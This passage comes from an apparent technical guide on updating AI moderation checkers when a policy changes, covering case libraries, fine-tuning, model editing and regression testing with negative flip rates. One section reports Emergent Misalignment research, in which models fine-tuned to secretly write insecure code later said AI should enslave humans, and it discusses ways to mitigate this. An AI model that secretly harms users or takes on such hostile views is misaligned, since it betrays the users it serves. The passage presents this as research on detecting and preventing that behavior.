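| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fixed examples | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
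| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw's scores hardly fell, so relabeling did make its verdicts follow the new policy. The comparison with the other methods is less informative, because Lu and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels or relabeled Class-RAG's library. They may have done neither, judging by the fine-tuned model's score of about 65%. If a model is right 77% of the time and one label in five is then changed, it will be right about 0.77 × 0.8 ≈ 62% of the time without an update, plus a few answers that become right by accident. This estimate is rough, since it treats precision and recall as accuracy and assumes that errors are evenly spread.

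The scores from before the change are therefore a fairer comparison of the methods when all of them have current labels. In those scores, CaseLaw led Class-RAG by about five points on average. Lu and colleagues also report scores by risk level rather than for the relabeled posts alone, so an average could hide errors on the posts the exemptions concerned.

The main test covered a single subject on the researchers' own platform, and all its exemptions made the policy more lenient. CaseLaw also scored best on a public dataset with five categories of content and on comments from three Reddit forums, but the policy did not change in those tests.

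### Which cases to store

CaseLaw's average F1 rose from 64.0% with a library of 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. A marketplace that starts with a few hundred decided listings is therefore unlikely to match the scores in the table.

The mix of cases in a library also affects performance. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Common labels can win votes just because more of their cases are nearby. Near-duplicates lowered F1 by a similar amount, to 69.5%, when they made up three-quarters of a library of the same size. If the policy lead stored every chef's knife that a seller appealed, near-identical knives could fill all 16 places in a vote and leave no room for a more relevant case.

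A mistaken label does less damage in a case library than in a general rule. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulations of safety checks for AI agents. One method showed the model corrected cases similar to the current one, and the other turned corrections into general rules. With accurate corrections, F1 was 89.1% for cases and 93.6% for rules, so rules carried over better to new situations. With 20% of the labels reversed, F1 fell to 86.3% for cases and 85.7% for rules.

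A single wrong case can affect every item that matches it. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and automatically removes matching posts. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the company wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a bank. Of the 215 users who appealed the resulting removals, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

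Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some Meta teams use. After a few successful appeals, it pauses enforcement against the matching content so that people can review that content again. The marketplace could do the same for its case library. The software records which cases decided each vote, so it can flag any case that keeps contributing to verdicts that sellers overturn on appeal.

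### The cost of a broad change

The policy lead can allow kitchen knives by adding one sentence to a policy text. In a case library, someone has to find and relabel every case that the sentence would cover. Lu and colleagues search for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a set of typical examples. Moderators then check the results and change the labels and the written reasons. Lu and colleagues do not report how long this took, but at 30 seconds per case, relabeling 8,000 cases would take about 67 hours. Any case the search misses keeps its old label and still counts in votes.

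Thresholds add further work. Lu and colleagues choose each one by testing how different values affect the share of violations caught and the share of safe posts wrongly flagged, which requires a separate set of posts with up-to-date labels. If a case is unusual, few posts in that set will resemble it, so its threshold will be little better than a guess. Relabeling a case can also make its threshold unsuitable. For example, the threshold for the chef's knife limited how many harmless listings it could help to block, but after the label changes from "block" to "allow", the same threshold determines how many dangerous listings it can help to release.

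Research on semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, suggests that a single threshold for all cases, though simpler, would work badly. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a threshold of 0.80 let a cache answer 85.6% of short search queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. Raising it to 0.99 cut the error rate to 1.37%, but the cache then answered only 10.9% of queries. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best threshold varied widely between stored items. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that thresholds also depend on the embedding model. A team that replaces that model therefore has to set new thresholds as well as re-encode the library.

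### New content and lost distinctions

If a new kind of listing resembles nothing in the library, CaseLaw refers it to a person, whose decision can become the first case of its kind. But a new product may closely resemble the wrong cases. A comb with a hidden blade could match dozens of cases about ordinary combs and go on sale by a unanimous vote of those cases, without human review.

Lu and colleagues keep new decisions in a separate store before adding them to the library. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and Lu and colleagues admit the batch only if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This keeps out many bad labels, though a batch in which one label in 20 is wrong can still pass. It also delays corrections that the policy lead may want to apply immediately.

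Relabeling also can't restore information that the extractor left out. Suppose the policy lead decides to allow swords for stage fighting, but only if they are blunt. If the extracted form doesn't mention sharpness, a blunt sword and a sharp one that are otherwise similar will have almost the same embedding. The software will then retrieve the same cases for both and give them the same verdict, however those cases are labeled. The four exemptions in Lu and colleagues' test evidently depended on details that NoteCap had kept, since CaseLaw's scores held up, but a future policy may depend on details that it leaves out.

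Even if the form quotes the seller's words, the embedding may not preserve their meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail to separate a sentence clearly from its negation. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) found the same problem in searches of biomedical texts, where the shared topic outweighed the negation. "The blade is sharpened" and "the blade is not sharpened" could therefore match the same precedents. To enforce the decision on stage swords, the marketplace would need a better extractor or embedding model, or an override rule that checks sharpness separately.

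## Retraining and editing the model's weights

A case library can apply only the distinctions that its embedding model preserves, and a policy text works only as well as the base model interprets it. If the marketplace's checker keeps confusing sharpened swords with blunt stage props no matter how the policy lead words the rule, engineers may have to change the model's weights. They can fine-tune the model on a batch of corrections, or use an editing method that computes a weight change for one fact at a time. Either method can also change other answers unintentionally.

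### From corrections to training examples

Fine-tuning needs inputs paired with correct outputs. The policy lead's corrections contain both, but older corrections may no longer match the policy. Suppose a log of 2,000 corrections includes 300 from before the knife decision that label chef's knives "block". If they stay in, the training data will contain near-identical knives with opposite labels. Someone who knows the current policy has to find these entries and relabel or remove them before training.

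The log also contains only errors. If most of them are kitchen knives that the checker wrongly blocked, the model could learn to allow anything with a blade. The team therefore has to add listings the checker handled correctly, especially similar ones that should be blocked, such as the dagger sold as cookware, and set some examples aside for testing.

A language model can write extra training examples. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system at Meta that looks for misleading ads, whose landing pages don't deliver what the ads promise. A language model wrote altered descriptions of real ads, some subtly misleading and others that only looked misleading. Adding these to the training data once raised F1 for legitimate ads by only about half a percentage point, from 74.21% to 74.75%, so invented variations are a weak substitute for an expert's real cases when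 those exist.

The expert controls the examples and their labels. Engineers choose which weights may change, how often the model sees each example, and how large each adjustment is. The expert also influences the result through the mix of examples, perhaps without realizing it, because 300 nearly identical examples of chef's knives count 300 times. The test set may be a better use of the expert's time than the training set. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on about 120,000 ads, labeled mostly by a larger model, and had specialists correct the labels on the roughly 2,000 test ads.

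### Full training or an adapter

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The cheaper alternative is to train an adapter and leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, which is 0.4% of the number in W. Ahmed and colleagues used rank 8 adapters for all their fine-tuning.

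Engineers can remove an adapter and get the old model back exactly, which helps if an update goes wrong. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the marketplace may lose it when the provider retires that model.

A small adapter can still have wide effects, because the software adds BA to the weights for every listing, including those for garden chairs. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Fully fine-tuned models generally learned the new subject better, but models trained with adapters kept more of their other abilities. An adapter is usually the better starting point for correcting a few kinds of listing in an otherwise good checker, because the team has more reason to protect what already works.

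### Old examples and the interval between runs

Training only on new corrections can undo earlier ones. The usual protection is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating models, cites a study of models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters. The models learned from large new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old material when the training included a small share of the old text and used a suitable schedule for the size of the weight adjustments.

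It also matters which old examples a team replays. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 new facts, one after another. Each step replayed three earlier facts and added examples of better and worse answers to unrelated requests. By the end, the model gave the new answer to 83.0% of the questions, compared with 65.7% without the earlier facts.

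Leaving out the unrelated requests hardly affected that score, which was still 82.6%. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the new facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%, so the model could recite the facts but almost never use them. The marketplace should therefore replay ordinary listings as well as past corrections. It also has to update the labels on the replayed corrections, or replay will reinforce the old knife policy.

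Retraining is slow, so the policy lead can put the knife decision into the policy text today and have engineers train it into the model later. If the marketplace retrains often, it has to repeat the testing each time and may have few new examples, but if it waits too long, temporary rules pile up outside the model. It makes sense to retrain when many corrections share a cause that rewording the policy has failed to fix, rather than on a fixed date.

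Engineers also have to decide where each training run starts. Continuing from the last version saves computing time but lets side effects accumulate. They can instead return to the original base model and train on all the current corrections together. This is often practical with adapters, and it means that an example the policy lead has withdrawn doesn't affect the new weights.

### How much a model forgets

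A model forgets when new training makes it lose earlier abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting question by question, because average accuracy can hide it. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and 700 afterward. Its accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points, but it may have lost 150 correct answers (15% of the questions) and gained 50 new ones.

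Some of the 150 were probably lucky guesses in the first place. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. They estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance as follows:

F(chance) = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example this is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3 = 0.02, so about 13% of the answers were really lost. Testers call the raw figure of 15% the negative flip rate.

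Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public benchmarks. The table lists the levels they reported. Pretraining is a model's initial, general training on a huge body of text, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests.

| Training | Forgetting | Gains on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
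| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, higher for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning examples added to an instruction-tuned model, small dataset | Low | Low |
| The same, large and varied dataset | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| The same, large dataset of code only | High | Low |

Two earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues list found larger losses, with drops of about 2% and 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The small-dataset result is encouraging for a team with a few thousand corrections, although those models were learning to reason, not to apply a marketplace's rules. The result for the narrow code dataset shows the risk of a training run that is both large and one-sided.

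Some of the measured forgetting was a failure to answer in the required form. Models trained on code gave a number when the test asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Hou and colleagues cite a similar finding, that part of the loss after fine-tuning is recoverable and that freezing the model's lowest layers largely prevents it. This helps an engineer repair the model, but it makes little difference to the marketplace, because a checker that replies with a program instead of "allow" has failed even if its weights still contain the relevant knowledge.

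The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. They usually forgot somewhat less in Harmon and colleagues' tests, but a study in the survey found that forgetting got worse with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a popular remedy, did not reliably help in Harmon and colleagues' tests, though they averaged only two versions at a time, while earlier work often combined eight or more.

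How much a model forgets during retraining may depend more on the kind of feedback than on the model's size. Hou and colleagues report that models tend to forget less when they learn from scores on their own answers than when they imitate answers from elsewhere, because learning from scores changes their original behavior less. Experts using this approach would grade the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate.

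### Side effects far from the subject

Fine-tuning can also give a model new bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

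A control experiment showed that insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile in other contexts. The original examples most likely taught the model something general about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user.

Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect, which matters more to doctors and lawyers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect answers about subjects such as health and law, and the models became misaligned more broadly. Accurate corrections from an expert should not cause this, but a clinic that exports its chatbot's errors together with the expert's corrections might train on the errors by mistake.

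The same researchers found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent the problem in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training they added an instruction that openly asked for the bad behavior, and they left it out when the model was in use. Training then put less pressure on the model to adopt the behavior by default, and the broader misalignment was much weaker. Both methods require someone to suspect a problem, and a test set made up only of listings would never reveal one. After a run, the team should therefore also ask the model questions unrelated to the marketplace.

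### Editing single facts

Model editing is meant to correct one answer without a training run, by changing only the weights that produce it. Many methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "president" and "Joe Biden". *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) explains how the most studied family of methods works.

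Engineers first choose a layer of the model that strongly affects its recall of facts. The software then searches for an internal signal, v, that would make the model give the new answer if that layer produced it. Finally, it calculates new weights Ŵ that turn the layer's input for the edited fact, k, into v, while changing the layer's response to other inputs, k₀, as little as possible:

minimize λ Σ ‖Ŵk₀ − W₀k₀‖² + Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖²

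W₀ is the old weight matrix. The first sum penalizes changes to other responses, the second penalizes failure to produce the new response, and λ sets the balance between them. The software can solve this equation directly, so an edit takes seconds.

Early tests suggested that such edits nearly always worked. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that the tests were too easy. Testers had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, a procedure called teacher forcing, so one wrong word could not lead to others. They had also cut off each response at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, but testers using the old method would have seen only the first, correct mention.

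Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and stop by themselves, and had another language model grade the answers. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. When they made 1,000 edits in a row, as a team that receives corrections every day would, success averaged 9.3% across six methods and three models.

That average includes a simple fine-tuning method that reached 40.5%. The other methods averaged about 2.8%. But the fine-tuning edits were hardly local, since after the 1,000 edits the models passed only 0.4% to 20% of the checks on unrelated facts. A method called GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers, but its edits were not reliable, with only about 2% of the edited answers correct.

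### Claims of stability over thousands of edits

Several teams have since reported methods that work over far longer sequences of edits. Gupta and colleagues found that in older methods every edit enlarged the numbers in the edited weight matrices, until the output of the edited layers overwhelmed that of the rest of the model. Their method, ENCORE, penalizes this growth. It also stops optimizing an edit as soon as the new answer is the most likely one. Older methods continued until the model gave an edited fact a probability of up to 99%, while an unedited model recalls a true fact with a probability of about 50%.

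*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates each change in one step and continually rescales the signals it uses, so that later edits remain comparable with earlier ones. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one small network to choose which layers to edit for each fact and another to calculate the change. HiEdit tended to edit different layers for facts about music than for facts about diseases.

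The table shows the methods' results on versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The results come from different datasets, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which method is better.

| Method | Number of edits | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 10,000, in batches of 100 | The new answer is more likely than the old one | 88.8% |
| UltraEdit | 2 million | The model's top prediction matches the new answer | 83.5% |
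| HiEdit | 8,000, one at a time | The model's top predictions match the words of the new answer | 82.1% |

ENCORE's measure is the most lenient. A model passes if it assigns the new answer even a slightly higher probability than the old one, although it might generate something else. In the same experiment, an older method, MEMIT, still scored 49.7% after leaving the model producing repetitive text, about the score expected from choosing between the two answers at random. HiEdit's result also depends on the measure. On a second dataset, its success rate was 66.5% when the test compared the two answers' likelihoods and 31.7% when the model's top predictions had to match the new answer.

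Side effects have been tested less thoroughly than the number of edits suggests. With ENCORE, the model's scores on six general tests stayed level through 10,000 edits. Gu and colleagues found almost no damage to general abilities after 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, but did not run those tests on a model with 2 million edits. They report that UltraEdit also outperformed other methods when a language model graded written answers, though cost limited that test to one dataset.

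In September 2026, Jung and colleagues compared teacher forcing with free generation after 1,000 edits. Under free generation, the success rate of AlphaEdit, one of the strongest older methods, fell from 91% to 60% on a Llama model and from 99% to 20% on a Qwen model. Their own method, GLIME, which uses the replay described above, reached 83% and 77% under free generation, but only 67% and 42% on a second dataset. They did not test ENCORE, UltraEdit or HiEdit, so the retest neither confirms nor refutes the claims made for them. It does show that the flaw Yang and colleagues found still inflates results, and that better methods can overcome part of it.

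### From facts to behavior

None of this shows that an expert could edit a policy into a model. The knife decision has exceptions and covers thousands of listings that sellers have not written yet, rather than a single subject with a short new answer. An edit that carries over to rewordings of a question may still not carry over from "chef's knife, 20 cm" to "paring knife, 9 cm".

The closest test to a moderation task is one of Gu and colleagues' datasets, in which the model judges whether evidence supports a statement. After 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, the Llama model gave the intended verdict for 95% of the edited statements and 92% of their paraphrases. Each edit targeted a single verdict, though, and nobody checked whether the model's verdicts on related statements also changed.

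Tests that require reasoning from an edited fact give more cause for doubt. When Jung and colleagues asked questions that combined several facts, the Llama model edited with GLIME answered only 18% correctly, and the Qwen model 17%. If a model can't reliably draw a conclusion from a new fact about a person, a team has little reason to expect it to apply a new rule about blades. GLIME's tests also covered only unrelated facts, while the rules on chef's knives, cleavers and daggers overlap.

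Editing the weights might suit a model that keeps repeating one outdated fact, such as the name of a drug's manufacturer, if the team can access them and has no simpler way to supply the right answer. For a change of policy, current evidence favors revising the policy text, adding to the case library or fine-tuning on varied examples.

### Separating the description from the verdict

Some designs reduce the part of a system that needs retraining. Ahmed and colleagues built a system in which one model summarizes an ad and its landing page in 200 to 400 words each. A second model takes only these summaries and the policy as input and classifies the ad as misleading or not. If the policy changes, engineers can in principle retrain the second model on text and leave the first unchanged.

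An expert can also see which half of the system failed. If a listing's photo shows a sharpened blade but the summary reads "blunt stage sword", the summary is wrong. If the summary is right but the verdict is wrong, the second model has misapplied the policy.

The table shows F1 scores for legitimate and misleading ads. For the last two rows, the researchers also trained the first model, rewarding it whenever its summary led the second model to the right verdict, and repeated the cycle three times with invented examples added.

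| Training | Legitimate ads | Misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| None, one model with the policy in its prompt | 64.1% | 91.8% |
| One model fine-tuned for the whole task | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Second model only | 74.2% | 92.5% |
| Both models | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Both models, with no real misleading ads | 78.2% | 93.6% |

Training only the second model came within about a point of training one model for everything, which supports retraining only the policy half. In the last row, a language model had invented every misleading example by altering descriptions of honest ads. A marketplace could therefore train a checker for a new ban before anyone breaks it, if the invented violations resemble what sellers later try.

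But the best results came from retraining the first model too. Its summaries then emphasized what the current policy needed, so they may omit details that a later policy needs, as the fixed forms in a case library can. Ahmed and colleagues never changed the policy during the experiment, so they did not test the design's main claimed advantage. They also used the same large model in every role, so the savings from a small second model are still hypothetical.

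### Rules and curves that experts can edit

An expert can also control retraining through rules. AIMEE, a tool that Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM studied in 2023, describes a trained classifier's behavior as if-then rules, which the user can change. The software relabels the training data to match, and engineers retrain the model on it. The policy lead could change "if the title contains 'knife', block" to allow cookware, and relabel thousands of old listings in one step. But a careless rule can mislabel many listings at once. This one would train the model to allow daggers listed as cookware.

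With a simple enough model, experts can skip retraining and change the parameters themselves. A generalized additive model, or GAM, calculates a separate contribution from each fact about a case and adds them up:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve or a short table that a doctor can read. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model of this kind predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, but that was because doctors had treated them more intensively. Using the score to decide who could go home would have put them in danger.

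*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays these curves and lets people redraw them with a mouse. Physicians used it to examine and fix models that predict the risk from pneumonia and sepsis. Suppose the constant is −2.0, a patient's age adds 0.9, and asthma subtracts 0.7. The log-odds are then −1.8, which is a risk of about 14%. If a physician sets the contribution of asthma to zero, the log-odds rise to −1.1 and the risk to 25%. The score of every patient without asthma stays the same, whereas no method for editing language models can guarantee that unrelated outputs won't change.

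The edit may still make the model look worse in tests. Asthma patients in the old records did survive more often, so a model that ignores this will predict those records less accurately. GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy, but the physician has to know why the number fell and whether to accept it. The method also needs data with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. A hospital has these for its pneumonia patients, but the marketplace would first have to extract them from its sellers' descriptions.

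## Testing a change before it goes live

A physician who redraws a curve in a simple risk model can tell in advance which patients' scores will change. Nobody can predict which of a language model's verdicts will change, even when the only edit is one new sentence in its policy text. The marketplace therefore has to run the old and new versions of its checker on the same listings and compare the verdicts before using the new version to decide what sellers may offer.

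### Counting what a change breaks

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 test listings with known right answers. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The table shows how that gain could have come about.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
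| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 50 old errors and makes 30 new ones. The negative flip rate (NFR) counts only the new errors:

NFR = cases that were right before and are wrong now / all test cases = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

The policy lead should also read those 30 listings, because the rate counts a blocked garden chair the same as a dagger left up for sale.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers at Amazon in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Each was 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

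A model that makes many errors will have more negative flips by chance, so Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate. If the two checkers' errors were unrelated, the new one would be wrong on 8% of the 900 listings the old one got right, which is 72. It is actually wrong on 30 of them, so the relative rate is 30 / 72, or about 42%.

Engineers can retrain a model to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model got right. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to copy the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed near 30%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explicitly limits the negative flip rate while teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions, since a model that declines too readily stops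 answering questions it used to get right.

Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the cases the old version got right, which would make the marketplace's rate 30 / 900, or 3.3%.

Prompt edits also flip individual answers between correct and incorrect. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise the prompts of two smaller models in up to three rounds. On 49 test questions about hearsay, a rule of evidence in US courts, one model went from 35 correct answers to 34, losing nine and gaining eight. In five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change.

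### Building a golden set

To find regressions, a team needs a golden set, meaning test cases whose correct answers experts have agreed on. The marketplace could choose listings that cover every part of its policy and have two experts separately label each one and write down their reasons. If their labels differ because the policy doesn't cover a listing, the policy lead has to decide the correct label before the listing is added, or leave it out.

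Past mistakes are another source of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set that covers the system's core work and the failures seen so far. The team reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or a large part of the reference documents changes. Each correction by the policy lead should therefore add a test case, much as each ripple-down rule is stored with the case that prompted it.

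The marketplace should also report results by group, such as kitchen knives, daggers and knife accessories. If 20 of the 1,000 listings are daggers, a version that wrongly allows all of them loses only two percentage points of overall accuracy. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing, favors groups of related cases over a single overall score, which it treats as too coarse. It also follows earlier work in favoring groups over single cases.

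Many teams have nothing this organized. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models. The practitioners often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document, and they judged most prompt edits by looking at a handful of outputs. On one team, three developers tried about 100 queries in sessions of one to two hours and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another practitioner could get people to review outputs only about once a month.

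### Growing the test set along with the prompt

Lee and Kahng built a tool that collects test cases as the user edits a prompt. It generates inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly and shows the model's responses. When a user marks a response as wrong, the tool asks for the reason and then generates three similar inputs for the user to label, which tests whether the reason holds beyond the first case. It suggests a revision to the prompt, adds all the labeled cases to the test set, and runs the new prompt on the whole set. A language model judges the new responses first, and the user can overrule it.

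Sixteen university students in South Korea used the tool to write moderation prompts. Each spent up to ten minutes with the full tool and up to ten with a plain version, in which they had to think up test cases themselves. One prompt was for a campus forum and the other for restaurant reviews. Each participant then labeled 20 real posts, and Lee and Kahng checked how well the model's classifications matched those labels.

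| | Full tool | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt versions saved | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Cases in the test set | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Share of added cases that exposed an error | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| F1 on the 20 posts | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The difference in F1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the larger test sets may not have caused it, because the plain version also lacked the suggested prompt revisions, which might have improved the prompts on their own. The participants had some training in AI and were filtering posts by their own standards, so a policy lead applying a company's rules might get different results. One participant also worried that some users would leave the judgments to the model instead of thinking for themselves.

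When a test set is built up from past failures, a good score on it is weak evidence that the model will handle new cases, because the user has revised the prompt to fix exactly those failures. In an experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when GPT-5 could see the test questions while revising the prompt, and 73.4% when it could not. Even when it could not see them, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose among prompts and 5.2 on unseen ones. The marketplace should keep some agreed listings away from whoever edits the policy text, and use them only for the final test.

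### Intended changes and regressions

Suppose 40 of the marketplace's 1,000 test listings are kitchen knives still labeled "block" from before the policy change. A new version that handles every listing correctly will then appear to have a negative flip rate of 4%.

The policy lead should therefore relabel the 40 knives, and do it before seeing the new version's verdicts. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust a doubtful label to match what the checker did. With the new labels in place, the team can sort the results:

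| Listing | Old verdict | New verdict | Right answer now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's knife | Block | Allow | Allow | Intended change |
| Paring knife | Block | Block | Allow | Change has not taken effect |
| Dagger sold as cookware | Block | Allow | Block | Regression |
| Garden chair | Allow | Block | Allow | Regression |
| Empty knife block | Block | Allow | Allow | Old error fixed |

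The paring knife does not count as a negative flip, because under the new labels both versions are wrong about it. A checker that did not apply the new policy at all would have a negative flip rate of zero. The team therefore needs to measure both the share of the 40 kitchen knives that the new version allows and the negative flip rate on the other 960 listings.

### How many cases are enough

If the new version makes no mistakes on 300 listings drawn at random, its true error rate could still be above zero. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

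0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases. On a marketplace with 100,000 new listings a day, an error rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 mistakes a day.

Random samples are even less useful for rare, serious errors. If one listing in 10,000 is a dagger disguised as cookware, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing one. To show that the checker wrongly allows fewer than one listing in 10,000, the team would need a random sample of about 30,000 with none wrongly allowed. Collecting 300 listings for disguised daggers and testing the checker on those takes much less work. If the checker blocks them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such listings.

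This holds only if the 300 daggers resemble the ones that sellers will post. Fifty slightly reworded copies of one listing count for little more than a single case. The calculation also fails if the team finds three errors, fixes them and reruns the same 300 listings, because the fixes were designed to remove those errors. The team needs new listings for the second test.

### Verdicts that vary from run to run

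A language model can give different answers to the same input, so some apparent regressions are due to chance. If the checker judges a listing correctly 90% of the time both before and after a change, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that one run of the old version is right and one run of the new version is wrong. Among 1,000 such listings, the team would see about 90 apparent regressions even though the checker's accuracy had not changed.

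*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 by asking each version 2,000 exam questions ten times. In an ordinary comparison, with one run per version at the most predictable setting, the result changed on 329 questions. The repeated runs showed no reliable change on 83 of these. The single runs also showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions where the model's success rate had reliably changed.

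Newer commercial models vary as well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the drop was statistically significant and amounted to at least 20 percentage points. They then picked one of the 50 runs at random for each model and question to see what a single run would have shown. Across the three pairs of models, single runs produced 175 apparent regressions:

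- 87 were reliable regressions.
- 54 remained uncertain even after 50 runs.
- 26 involved practically no change.
- 8 were questions on which the newer model had reliably improved.

In all, 202 results had become reliably worse, so the single runs caught 43% of them. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, and a checker will give more consistent verdicts on easy listings, such as those for garden chairs. But its verdicts probably vary most on the policy lead's hardest listings.

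Cacioli suggests that three runs per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison. That may be true for a whole test set, but three runs are too few to judge a single listing. If a listing gets three right verdicts before a change and three wrong ones after it, chance would divide those six verdicts that way one time in 20. With five right verdicts before and five wrong ones after, it would be one time in 252. The marketplace could run its whole golden set a few times and spend extra runs on the listings where a mistake would do the most harm. It should also run the old version against itself to see how many verdicts flip when nothing has changed.

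### From the test set to live traffic

Even a good golden set contains only listings that someone thought to include, so many teams release a change in stages. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe such a procedure at Uber. Their software checks messages to and from the company's AI agents against written lists of what each agent may and may not do. An update to these lists goes through six stages:

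1. **Copy.** Staff edit a copy of the lists, and the version in use stays as it is. The finished copy becomes a fixed snapshot, which later edits can't alter.
2. **Offline tests.** The snapshot has to meet thresholds, set in advance, for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. It must pass on a golden set of clear cases, a set of attacks and difficult cases, and a sample of live traffic.
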